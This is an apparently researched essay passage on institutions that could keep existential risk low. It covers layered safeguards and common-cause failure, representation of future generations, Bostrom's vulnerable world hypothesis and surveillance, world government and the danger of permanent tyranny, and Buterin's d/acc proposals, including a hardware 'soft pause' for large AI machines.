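Protective institutions would have to stop dangers from developing into existential catastrophes. In such a catastrophe, someone builds something dangerous or it arises naturally, it does harm through accident, malice or war, the harm spreads across the world, and the survivors fail to rebuild. Institutions can interrupt this sequence by finding dangers early, restraining dangerous technology, settling conflicts before they escalate, responding to disasters and preserving the means of recovery. To keep the risk low permanently, they must continue all this work even after centuries in which nothing has gone wrong.

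Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report*, written for charitable donors, divides the work of protection into six functions: foresee, understand, prevent, prepare, respond and recover. A society that neglected the last three would have to be extremely good at the first three.

Societies usually learn to manage a danger by suffering from it. Fires led to building codes, and air crashes led to safer aircraft. Ord argues that this method fails for existential risks, because humanity can't learn from a catastrophe that ends its future. Protective institutions have to act against dangers that have never done serious harm, which makes their work harder to fund and judge.

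### Finding new dangers and restraining them

The search for asteroids shows how well foresight can work. According to the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), astronomers had found about 94 per cent of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre across, and NASA believed it had found all those at least 10 kilometres across. But nobody had a feasible way to deflect one more than a few kilometres wide.

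New inventions are harder to predict than asteroid orbits. Few people in 1900 could have predicted nuclear weapons or engineered pandemics. The Global Priorities Project recommends permanent "horizon scanning" bodies to monitor emerging technologies and identify risks as they develop.

Inventors can't do the horizon scanning alone. *Planet in Peril* (Bess, 2022) recounts how the physicist Edward Teller asked in 1942 whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the nitrogen in the air. Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and later papers by colleagues settled the matter. The physicists were right, but they were also building the bomb, and they worked in secret. A horizon-scanning body would need enough expertise to repeat such a calculation, and the right to see it before the test.

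When an institution warns that work is dangerous, someone must be able to stop it. The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. It came into force in 1989, and nearly every state has ratified it, although no central body enforces it. Members may not trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and a common fund helps poorer members pay for substitutes, so joining costs less than staying out. The Global Priorities Project reports a forecast that the ozone layer will fully recover by mid-century.

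The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has been much less successful. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme for years after joining. Ord notes that the convention's support unit had four employees and a smaller budget than the average McDonald's.

The two treaties differ in what a country gives up by complying. Manufacturers could replace the ozone-destroying chemicals, and no army depended on them. Bess argues that rivalry between states defeats most attempts to restrain powerful technologies, because each state fears being at the mercy of whoever builds them first. Ord therefore favours speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, for example by developing better vaccines before engineered diseases become easy to make. Rivals would have to give up less than under a ban, but someone would still have to judge correctly which technologies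 are protective.

### Conflict, disaster and recovery

Some tools for settling conflicts are simple. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so the two governments set up a direct line the following year. But Bess thinks lasting safety requires a worldwide system of collective security, built in small steps over the next century. Bess's precedent is western Europe, where countries that had fought each other for centuries took about four decades, starting in 1950, to reach the Maastricht Treaty. That precedent is encouraging, but those countries had a common enemy and an American security guarantee, which a world system would lack.

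The most concrete proposal for disasters is to rehearse the response. The Global Priorities Project found that most epidemic planning dealt with modest outbreaks in a single country. It proposed international exercises in which officials respond to a hypothetical pathogen worse than any natural disease. These exercises can reveal, before a real outbreak, that two agencies each expect the other to act or that several countries are counting on the same vaccine stocks.

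Rehearsing for the wrong disaster can mislead planners about how prepared they are. Founders Pledge notes that the United Kingdom was supposedly among the best-prepared countries before COVID-19 but performed worse than people had hoped. The UK's public inquiry later concluded that the government had prepared for the wrong kind of pandemic, influenza. Exercises should therefore cover a range of threats, including some that planners consider unlikely.

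Recovery matters most for dangers that nobody can prevent. The Global Priorities Project thinks little can be done about the largest volcanic eruptions beyond predicting them better and building resilience, especially by developing foods that don't need sunlight.

The seed vault on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen is a store of this kind, where gene banks around the world deposit duplicates of their seeds. When the Syrian war cut researchers off from their collection near Aleppo, they withdrew their duplicates in 2015, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later sent fresh copies back. The vault helped because it was far from the war. In 2016, eight years after it opened, meltwater ran into its entrance tunnel. The seeds were unharmed, but Norway had to rebuild the tunnel, which shows that even a store in permafrost needs people to look after it.

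### How much can layers of safeguards achieve?

If restraint fails, response may still contain the damage, and if response fails, survivors may still recover. Suppose one invention per century could cause an existential catastrophe, and does so only if restraint, response and recovery all fail. If each fails independently 5 per cent of the time, the risk is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000 per century.

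With three independent safeguards, the risk is 400 times lower than with one, but still 12,500 times too high for a 90 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. At that rate, the total risk would reach the limit for the whole period after about 84,000 years. Seven independent safeguards would be enough, if anyone could devise them. Three would also be enough if dangerous inventions eventually ran out, since a hundred such inventions would carry a total risk of about 1.2 per cent.

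The weak point is the assumption that safeguards fail independently. Suppose each safeguard still fails 5 per cent of the time, but a tenth of those failures come from a single cause that disables every safeguard at once. That cause alone produces a risk of 0.5 per cent, or 1 in 200, per century, however many safeguards there are.

| Safeguards, each failing 5% of the time | Risk per century |
|---|---|
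| One | 1 in 20 |
| Three, independent | 1 in 8,000 |
| Seven, independent | about 1 in 1.3 billion |
| Three, with a tenth of failures shared | about 1 in 200 |
| Seven, with a tenth of failures shared | about 1 in 200 |
| *Level needed for a 90% chance of a billion years* | *about 1 in 100 million* |

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the external power supply, and the tsunami it set off flooded most of the backup generators. Institutions can also fail together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that failures may become correlated if essential institutions rely on the same AI models or infrastructure, and that the institutions that prevent a catastrophe may be the ones a society needs to recover from it.

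A protective measure can also make another disaster worse. Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but if people stopped replenishing a thick layer of them for more than a few months, temperatures would rise very fast. The Global Priorities Project warns that a war or pandemic could cause such an interruption. Survivors would then face rapid warming as well.

Safeguards can have correlated failures even when nothing breaks them all at once, because some inventions may be harder to control than others. If one invention in ten has a 30 per cent chance of defeating each safeguard, and the rest have about a 2.2 per cent chance, each safeguard still fails 5 per cent of the time on average. But the chance that all three fail rises to about 1 in 370. A good average record is therefore weak evidence of safety, since the rare, difficult cases account for nearly all the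 risk.

A civilisation therefore gains more from varying its safeguards than from adding similar ones. A seed store with its own power supply, run by another country that judges the risks independently, could be worth more than several run by the same ministry.

### Who would control the protectors?

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use the term "existential safety system" for an organisation, made up of people, automated tools or both, that exists mainly to protect the public from dangers on this scale. They think some government agencies might already qualify. They describe four possible mandates:

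- watching the world's manufacturing capacity, and warning if some group could soon build a destructive technology easily
- forecasting hazardous technical advances
- predicting catastrophic conflicts between powerful states, companies or AI systems, and alerting people with legitimate means of defusing them
- issuing shutdown commands to powerful automated systems that have become dangerous

Three of the four end in a warning to human authorities, and only the last involves direct intervention. But Critch and Krueger stress that even monitoring gives a system great influence, which people could misuse by accident or on purpose. For example, a body that knows every factory's capabilities would be useful to anyone planning to seize power.

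They expect strong pressure to share control among countries. If countries couldn't agree on how to share it, the system might never get built, and the world would have to accept more risk or give up valuable activities that are unsafe without the system.

Shared control also has a safety benefit. One government might accept some risk to everyone for the sake of its own political aims, but a partner with different aims would have no reason to. Critch and Krueger suggest giving each member of a diverse committee the authority to start a shutdown. This makes false alarms more common. If ten members each call an unnecessary halt 1 per cent of the time, the committee will halt needlessly almost 10 per cent of the time. That may be acceptable for a factory or a laboratory, where a halt costs money, but it would be reckless for a system that is itself holding a danger back. Critch and Krueger also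 warn that more members can mean groupthink or diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone assumes somebody else is watching.

### Representing people who do not exist yet

Most people who would benefit from lasting safety have not been born. The Global Priorities Project describes the result as free riding across time, in which people alive now enjoy the benefits of doing nothing and later generations suffer the consequences. Barrett and Schmidt (2022) argue in *Longtermist political philosophy* that the standard case for longtermism (roughly, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority) is more robust for institutions than for individuals.

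Tyler John and William MacAskill propose four reforms in a chapter of *The Long View*, edited by Cargill and John (2021). Research institutes and archivists inside government would study long-term trends and preserve what officials learn. Posterity impact assessments would require lawmakers to consider a measure's effects on later generations, much as environmental assessments examine the effects of building projects. Citizens in futures assemblies would deliberate on behalf of future people. The most ambitious reform is a legislative house for future generations.

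The institutes and assessments address ignorance, while the assemblies and the legislative house address motives. Some evidence suggests that motives can change when someone has the job of speaking for later people. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo and colleagues, 2017), groups of three chose between taking more money for themselves and leaving more for the groups that followed. 28 per cent of groups left more, compared with 60 per cent when one member was assigned to represent the later groups. But the sums were small, and no lobbyists or voters were pressing the groups to take more for themselves.

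Members of a legislative house would need a reason to keep serving people who can't vote them out. One possible device is to set their pensions decades later, according to how a later house judges their record. The later house would be judged in the same way, so each house would have some reason to look a generation further ahead. But a later house could only judge gambles that civilisation had survived, so one that had carried a 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation would look like a success if it paid off. The later house would have to judge the decision and not the outcome. That would require an honest record of what people knew at the time, so the archivists who kept it may matter more than expected.

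Several countries have tried weaker versions of these ideas. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. The commission could demand information from public bodies and ask for time to examine bills, which could delay their passage. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament appointed no successor, and it later abolished the post. Hungary elected a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2008, but less than four years later it merged the office into that of a general ombudsman and reduced its role. Sweden appointed a minister for future issues in 2014 and dropped the post in 2016.

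Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future has lasted since 1993, and Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. Both mainly advise, and neither can block a law. There are too few cases to conclude that only weak bodies survive, and Hungary was reorganising its whole constitution at the time. But the Israeli case shows that a body that can obstruct a government on behalf of people who have no votes depends on that government's tolerance.

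### What would a longtermist society look like?

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar consider a more thorough change in "What Would a Longtermist Society Look Like?", a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). They imagine strictly longtermist societies, which judge actions almost entirely by their expected effects on the far future, and partly longtermist ones, which give those effects only some of the weight. They doubt that a state and all its citizens would ever be strictly longtermist. They think a strictly longtermist state whose citizens have mixed views is more plausible, as is a society in which the state and its citizens are both partly longtermist.

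Their main finding is that even the strict state would spend heavily on people alive today. It would need educated workers for difficult research, and unhappy people are less productive. It would also need the support of citizens who don't share its aims. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar compare it to a company that provides good offices, food and entertainment to make more money for its shareholders. The state could leave much of this provision to markets and adjust prices with taxes and subsidies.

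A company has no commercial reason to look after people who will never work for it again, and a longtermist state might neglect them too. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar accept that such a state might decide not to fund palliative care or long retirements. If it came to need fewer workers, it would have less reason to look after anyone. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar also worry that a dogmatic state might indoctrinate its citizens and so prevent them from finding better views. Permanent indoctrination could itself be an existential catastrophe, so even a state that aimed only at avoiding such catastrophes would have a reason to permit dissent.

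The EA Forum essay *A Response to Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar* treats this danger as inherent in the design. Nobody can check for centuries whether a policy has helped the far future, so officials must rely on substitutes they can measure now. They then pursue the substitutes, promote people who believe in them and sideline those who object. The essay gives the example of Soviet planning, under which factories met tonnage targets by making heavy, useless goods.

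This objection is fair for a state with a single remote goal, but applies less to some of the protective tasks. Inspectors can find out this year whether a laboratory leaks or a warning system works. The essay credits the Montreal Protocol's success partly to results that people could verify early. Its suggested remedies include paying critics from the budgets of the programmes they criticise, and requiring several bodies with conflicting interests to approve major commitments. Both would also help keep safeguards independent.

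### Staying alert when nothing happens

A successful protective institution has little evidence of its success because people can't see the catastrophes it prevented, so its budget looks the same as that of an institution that was never needed.

In the worked example, response and recovery would rarely face a real test. With one dangerous invention per century and a 5 per cent failure rate, restraint would fail about once in 2,000 years, and response would not be needed until then. Recovery would first be needed after about 40,000 years. Either could decay completely without anyone noticing, and it would then fail far more often than the assumed 5 per cent of the time.

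Attention suffers even over much shorter periods. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target in a series of images. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did.

Organisations can also mistake luck for safety. After several flights, Space Shuttle engineers found that hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until a seal failure destroyed *Challenger* in 1986.

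Some institutions have stayed careful for decades. Critch and Krueger point to research on "high reliability organisations", which run hazardous operations with very few accidents. Examples include aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and American air traffic control.

The aviation industry stays alert to failure by collecting reports of small failures. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, and pilots who promptly report an honest mistake can usually avoid a penalty. This lets investigators learn from near misses long before a crash. In airport security, software adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary luggage and records whether the screener notices. Screeners then see targets regularly, and a decline in their vigilance shows up within weeks.

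Dutch flood defence relies more on law and money. Engineers had warned for years that the dikes were too low before the flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people. The law now sets safety standards for the main defences and requires regular inspections. Regional water boards raise their own taxes, so dikes don't have to compete with schools for funds. In 2011, after almost sixty years without a comparable disaster, an assessment found that about a third of the main defences fell short of the standard.

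Near-miss reports, planted tests and protected funding could help an institution that guards against existential risks. But airlines can learn from millions of flights a year, and the Dutch from past floods. An institution preparing for an unprecedented danger would rely far more on drills, which only test responses to scenarios their designers have imagined.

Drills can themselves be dangerous. In 1979 a training scenario got into the live computers of the American missile warning system, which then showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the radar and satellite data and recognised the mistake within minutes. If a civilisation ran one such drill a year, each would need to have less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of causing a catastrophe, or the drills alone would use up its risk budget.

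## Would the world need a single political authority?

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are so hard to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a world where physics allows anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would make the same discovery, and no government could confiscate all the world's glass. Sooner or later a few people would destroy cities out of hatred or curiosity, or for ransom.

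In Bostrom's urn of inventions, a technology like this is a black ball, which nobody can put back once someone has drawn it. According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, the urn holds at least one. Continued technological development will then at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

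- states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the most serious crimes
- no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake
- people and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves

In such a world, a technology could lead to disaster in four ways.

| Vulnerability | Example | Why disaster follows | Main remedy |
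|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Easy nuclear weapons | A few malicious people are enough | Preventive policing everywhere |
| Type 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Powerful states have strong reasons to attack | Global governance |
| Type 2b | Much worse global warming | Many people gain from small acts that add up to a disaster | Global governance with ordinary law enforcement |
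| Type 0 | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Nobody recognises the danger in time | More caution and research |

A world authority would help least with hidden dangers. In what Bostrom calls a Type 0 vulnerability, even well-coordinated decision-makers would go ahead with a dangerous technology because they wrongly believed that its benefits outweighed its risks. A single authority could make that mistake on everyone's behalf. Scientists made a similar error before the American Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954. They predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, but they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium, and the actual yield was 15 megatons.

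The vulnerable world hypothesis could be true even if no invention threatened an existential catastrophe. It concerns devastation, which Bostrom defines as an event that kills 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. Humanity could recover from either. Bostrom mentions a stronger version about existential catastrophe but sets it aside. Only that version would show that a civilisation must leave the semi-anarchic condition to bring its existential risk close to zero.

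### Policing everyone

Bostrom considers two other general responses and finds them weak. Stopping all invention would mean permanent stagnation, itself an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives would have to work on almost everyone. If the number of malicious people needed to devastate civilisation with some new weapon could lie anywhere across five orders of magnitude, halving the number of such people would prevent the disaster in only about 6 per cent of cases, because halving is a change of just 0.3 of an order of magnitude. Bostrom's own rough figure is 5 to 10 per cent.

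That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing means catching people before they act, because the threat of punishment won't deter everyone. In Bostrom's most extreme illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers review whatever it flags. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

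Even surveillance might not protect a civilisation for long. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. One in a million is about 8,000 people today. If each made one attempt, and any success would be an existential catastrophe, the police could miss no more than about 1 attempt in 76,000 to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all. If 8,000 people tried every century for a billion years, the police could miss only about 1 in 760 billion to have the same chance. No police force could be that reliable, so surveillance could at best protect a civilisation until someone found a defence against the weapon or a way to make it harder to build.

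Policing would have to cover every country. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. Effective global governance would compel it to monitor its citizens, and would stop states from striking first or racing to build dangerous weapons.

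Bostrom doesn't conclude that the world should build either system. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and thinks only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The more probable the hypothesis is, the stronger the reason it gives for much stronger policing and governance. This is only one consideration, and Bostrom deliberately says little about the reasons against.

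Waiting for proof would be risky, however, because a black ball might be used within days of its discovery, while a surveillance system or a treaty takes years to set up. The record on nuclear weapons is also discouraging, since both superpowers accepted that the danger was real, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

### What counts as a single authority?

A singleton is a single highest authority, and it need not be an AI system. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes it as able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory.

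A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few basic rules and otherwise left people alone. It might not have a government at all. If enough people adopted a moral code under which they favoured others who followed it, everyone else would have a reason to join, and the code could eventually coordinate the whole world. However, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

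All singletons can solve global coordination problems. They could end arms races, for example, or prevent a race to colonise space that would waste most of the resources there. They could also contain many groups with different aims, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers into states and international organisations.

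### A world system of governance

In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) defend in more detail the idea that a united world would be safer. They have in mind a set of global institutions that would greatly reduce the risk of war between states, make cooperation much easier, and have the accepted authority to settle disputes. This could be a world state or a voluntary union of sovereign countries. They argue that such a system would lower the risk of extinction in three ways.

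A single political authority would make war between great powers less likely. Jebari and Adler think only such a war could involve enough weapons to threaten extinction. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan with their present arsenals would be terrible, but it probably wouldn't cause a nuclear winter severe enough to kill everyone.

A single political authority would also end the rivalry that makes great powers careless in peacetime. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax. Jebari and Adler expect competition over AI to make states neglect safety in a similar way.

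Finally, global institutions would help countries act together. They could penalise countries that left others to pay for cutting emissions, build enough trust to make an asteroid deflection system safe to develop, and free some of the money the world spends on its armed forces, which came to $2.4 trillion in 2023.

Jebari and Adler define the system by its effects, which include less war and easier cooperation, so it would have those effects by definition. It is harder to say whether institutions with those effects will ever exist.

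Three schools of thought in international relations address this question. *Realists* hold that states put their own security first because no higher authority protects them. Most realists have rejected the idea of a world state, but nuclear weapons changed some minds. James Burnham argued in 1947 that the bomb would either destroy civilisation or lead to a world empire that controlled all such weapons.

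*Liberals* expect trade, international institutions and democracy to bind countries together. Countries that trade have more to lose from war. Institutions are hard to set up but easy to maintain, so states have a reason to stay in them, and democracies seldom fight one another. The likely result is a union in which war is almost impossible, much like the European Union. Jebari and Adler point out that world trade rose from about 25 per cent of global output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022, and suggest that a world system would therefore take a few centuries to emerge rather than a few thousand years. But nearly all of that rise had happened by 2008, and heavy trade between Britain and Germany did not prevent war in 1914.

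*Constructivists* think that states' behaviour depends largely on shared ideas, such as honour and recognition. The main constructivist argument for a world state is Alexander Wendt's, discussed below.

Support from three schools is weaker than it looks, because the schools disagree with one another. The realist John Mearsheimer argues that institutions merely reflect the interests of powerful states, and that oceans stop any one state from dominating the world. Jebari and Adler reply that modern technology can project power across oceans, but they don't address his point about institutions. If he is right about institutions, a world system could not develop in the way liberals propose.

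### Is a world state inevitable?

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, defines a world state as an organisation with a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He guesses that one will emerge within 100 to 200 years.

The argument begins with states that don't trust one another. They have to arm, and those that fall behind in technology risk defeat, so war becomes more and more destructive until no state can protect its citizens alone. But Wendt doesn't think fear of war is enough to create a world state. Nuclear powers can deter each other, and may prefer a standoff to giving up their sovereignty. Even if all of them would be safer under a common power, each may be afraid to disarm first. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority had control of nuclear energy, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed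 before it accepted controls, and the talks failed.

Wendt explains the rest of the path to a world state through what Hegel called the struggle for recognition. People and nations want others to accept them as equals with rights, sometimes enough to risk their lives for it. Unequal recognition is unstable because those who aren't accepted as equals fight back, and because respect from people one considers inferior means little. Wendt expects this struggle to take the world through five stages: a system of states, a society of states, a world society, collective security and a world state. Until the last stage, a great power can withdraw its recognition of others and attack them.

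This world state might be quite loose. Countries could keep their own laws, cultures and even armies, as long as they could not go to war on their own authority. Wendt says a completed European Union, extended to the whole planet, would qualify.

As evidence of a trend, Wendt cites an estimate that the number of independent political communities fell from 600,000 in 1000 BC to about 200 today. At the same average percentage rate of decline, reaching one would take about another 2,000 years. If existential risk stayed at Ord's estimate of one in six per century, humanity would have a 69 per cent chance of surviving two more centuries, but less than a 3 per cent chance of surviving twenty. Many of the earlier communities also disappeared through conquest, which is far more dangerous between nuclear powers.

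Vaughn Shannon argued in his exchange with Wendt, *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), that a world state is not inevitable because people remain free to choose otherwise. Wendt's prediction is also hard to test, because he allows for so many routes and such long reversals that almost anything that happens this century would be compatible with an eventual world state. His theory gives some reason to think a world state is possible, but not enough to plan on one.

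### Restraint without a monopoly of force

Daniel Deudney, another realist, agrees that nuclear weapons have left states unable to protect their citizens. Wendt quotes a comparison in which states used to be like billiard balls and are now like eggs. But Deudney opposes giving one body a monopoly of force, because that would replace many dangerous arsenals with a single one that nobody could resist.

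As Jebari and Adler describe it, Deudney's alternative is a federal system that restrains the weapons themselves. States would demobilise many of them, separate the means of using the rest and slow the procedures for launching an attack. They might store warheads far from missiles, for example. Nobody could use the weapons without the agreement of several independent authorities. Even the strongest states would depend on the system for their security, so they would have good reason to preserve it.

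Such a system would deal well with a first strike that is safe for the attacker, because preparations for an attack would be slow and visible. It would do much less about a weapon that anyone could make at home, since there would be no arsenal to lock up. How much central authority the world needs therefore depends on which technologies are possible. Mutual restraint may be enough if the worst dangers come from a few governments, but if they come from millions of individuals, every country would need strong policing, and some global body might have to ensure that each country provided it.

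### Would unity lower the risk enough?

Thorstad doubts that political unity would make the world safe enough. *High risk, low reward* argues that a national government undervalues the survival of humanity because it cares mainly about its own citizens. If the government of a country with 5 per cent of the world's population came to govern the whole world, it would have 20 times as many people to protect, so reducing existential risk would matter at most 20 times as much to it. But pessimists about present risk need the danger to fall by a factor of thousands.

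Jebari and Adler answer Thorstad's argument by saying that a world system would change the situation governments face as well as how much they care about survival. The American and Soviet governments had strong reasons to keep their own citizens alive, but they still built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads because each feared the other. Caring 20 times as much about survival might only have made them arm faster. Ending the rivalry would have removed the main reason to arm, and Thorstad's calculation puts no limit on how much safer that could make the world.

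Ending rivalry would also remove only the part of existential risk that rivalry causes. If that part is 95 per cent, ending rivalry completely would cut the risk by a factor of 20, and if it is 99 per cent, by a factor of 100. A billion-year future requires the risk to fall from one in six per century to 1 in 100 million. Ending rivalry could achieve this only if rivalry caused all but about one part in 17 million of the risk. That isn't credible, because even a united world could suffer a laboratory accident, an engineered plague released by terrorists or a disaster with an AI system that its builders misunderstood.

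Jebari and Adler say that it is hard to predict how much a world system would reduce existential risk. They say it would make civilisation more likely to survive the following centuries and perhaps millennia, but that their argument may not show that civilisation could last for a billion years. A world system might be an important step towards existential security, but other measures would have to provide most of the protection.

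### When the protector is the danger

Jebari and Adler discuss only extinction, but a world authority could also become a permanent tyranny.

The economist Bryan Caplan explains in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), that Stalin and Mao were secure in power while millions starved. Soviet and Chinese communism softened after the two leaders died, because their successors were less willing to sacrifice lives and wealth. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards free markets, and Gorbachev's reforms ended with the collapse of the Soviet Union.

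Caplan thinks these leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could isolate itself, but it would then stop learning from other countries and fall behind them. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because its officials would have no better society to compare with their own and it could stagnate without losing to a rival. New technology might also solve the problem of succession, for instance through brain scans that exposed secret doubters or treatments that kept a dictator alive indefinitely.

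The same reasoning applies to any bad singleton. As Bostrom notes, no competitor could overtake it, no neighbour could intervene and nobody could emigrate. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that even under a less extreme world government, people who suffered from its policies could not "vote with their feet".

Caplan puts the probability that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand at 5 per cent. The figure falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country remains. Caplan admits that these are guesses. Together they imply at most a one in five chance of a world government of any kind over that period.

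These guesses are still useful for comparing a thousand years under many governments with a thousand years under one. The table counts such a tyranny as an existential catastrophe and shows how far a world government would have to reduce all other existential risks to make up for the extra danger of tyranny.

| Other existential risk per century with many governments | Level a world government would have to reach |
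|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 14% |
| 10% | 7.4% |
| 5% | 2.2% |
| 3% | 0.2% |
| 2% | even zero would be too high |

If the danger is as great as Ord thinks and would stay that great for ten centuries, a world government would be worth the risk even if it reduced the danger only slightly. If the danger is below about 2.8 per cent per century, even perfect protection would not be worth the risk. People who disagree about world government may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous the present world is.

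The estimate of 25 per cent may be too high. It rests on the history of a handful of regimes, none of which governed the world. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, points out that a regime would have to take several unlikely steps, first gaining control over much of the world and then entrenching itself. But a world government would make the first step easier, because an aspiring dictator would only have to capture one institution.

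In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan answered that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, and that the danger was what it might later become.

Hobson and Corry's distinction between a threat, which is direct and looming, and a risk, which may be distant and uncertain, helps to explain how the decline might happen. Emergency powers against a threat can end when the threat passes, but powers that depend on risk need never end, because some risk always remains. An authority tasked with keeping existential risk near zero for a million years could claim to be in a permanent emergency.

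Hobson and Corry also ask who would decide what "humanity" is and what protecting it requires. Past appeals to humanity or civilisation have excluded some people, and a world authority could do the same by treating its opponents as enemies of the species. This warning is serious, but it doesn't establish how likely such abuse is or how else to control the dangers. Hobson and Corry are less fair when they say Bostrom's approach leads to pervasive surveillance, since he leaves open whether the benefits of surveillance would outweigh its harms.

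### Limits on a world authority

One reply is to give the authority very limited powers. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop acts that an overwhelming majority strongly opposes and to solve international problems that would otherwise devastate civilisation, not the power to run schools or set wages. But his argument doesn't require the authority to be legitimate. Bostrom notes that, in theory, a superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

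It may also be hard to keep a mandate narrow. Caplan expects that a world environmental agency with enough power to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. Before 1991, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors mostly visited nuclear sites that governments had declared, and they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, so the agency sought access to more places and information. Inspectors looking for a weapon that anyone could make at home would need to go almost everywhere.

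Dividing power would make the authority harder to capture. Wendt's world state could leave armies in the hands of its members, and Deudney's system would prevent anyone from using the worst weapons alone. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might preserve different kinds of society within it. That would restore some of the comparisons between societies that helped discredit Soviet rule, provided that people could travel and report freely.

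However, a divided authority may fail to act when it should. If five bodies must all consent, and each independently refuses a tenth of the time when it should agree, the authority will fail to act in 41 per cent of the cases where it should. The rules could require broader agreement for powers that are more dangerous if abused. For example, a single member might be able to demand an inspection, while the use of force would require broad agreement. This would allow quick inspections while making it hardest to approve the actions most useful to a tyrant.

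Surveillance is especially hard to control because the people it harms may never find out. Bostrom proposes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed. The world could also build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off until a black ball appeared. But Bostrom concedes that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government might switch it on for its own purposes.

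Oversight can also fail when the bodies responsible for it are still in place. From 2006, a special American court secretly approved the bulk collection of domestic phone records. The public learned of the programme in 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden took documents to Hong Kong and gave them to journalists. Two years later, an appeals court ruled that Congress had not authorised it. A world authority could also have independent courts and a free press, but a whistleblower would have nowhere to flee unless its members kept the power to refuse extradition.

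## Could a world of many independent powers be as safe?

A world of independent powers has no single institution for a tyrant to capture. Without such an institution, its safety would have to come from technology that makes attack difficult, fear of retaliation, or the distance between the powers.

### Making attack harder than defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, wants inventors to prioritise technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. He calls this programme d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. The summit where Buterin (2024) presented *The d/acc Vision* covered fields including defence against disease, computer security, better public knowledge and physical resilience. A town with clean indoor air, secure computers and its own emergency food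 would have less need for a powerful government to police potential attackers.

AI is a partial exception. According to Coinlive's summary, Buterin's January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later* proposes legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" built into industrial computing hardware. Large AI machines would stop working unless several international bodies signed a fresh authorisation every week, and nobody could authorise some machines without authorising all of them. The Japanese exchange bitbank, in its report on the updated Ethereum plans, says Buterin has since restated d/acc with more emphasis on near-term uses such as checking computer code. But the soft pause shows that even a programme for decentralised safety would give a few bodies the power to shut down everyone's large AI machines when the danger is great enough.

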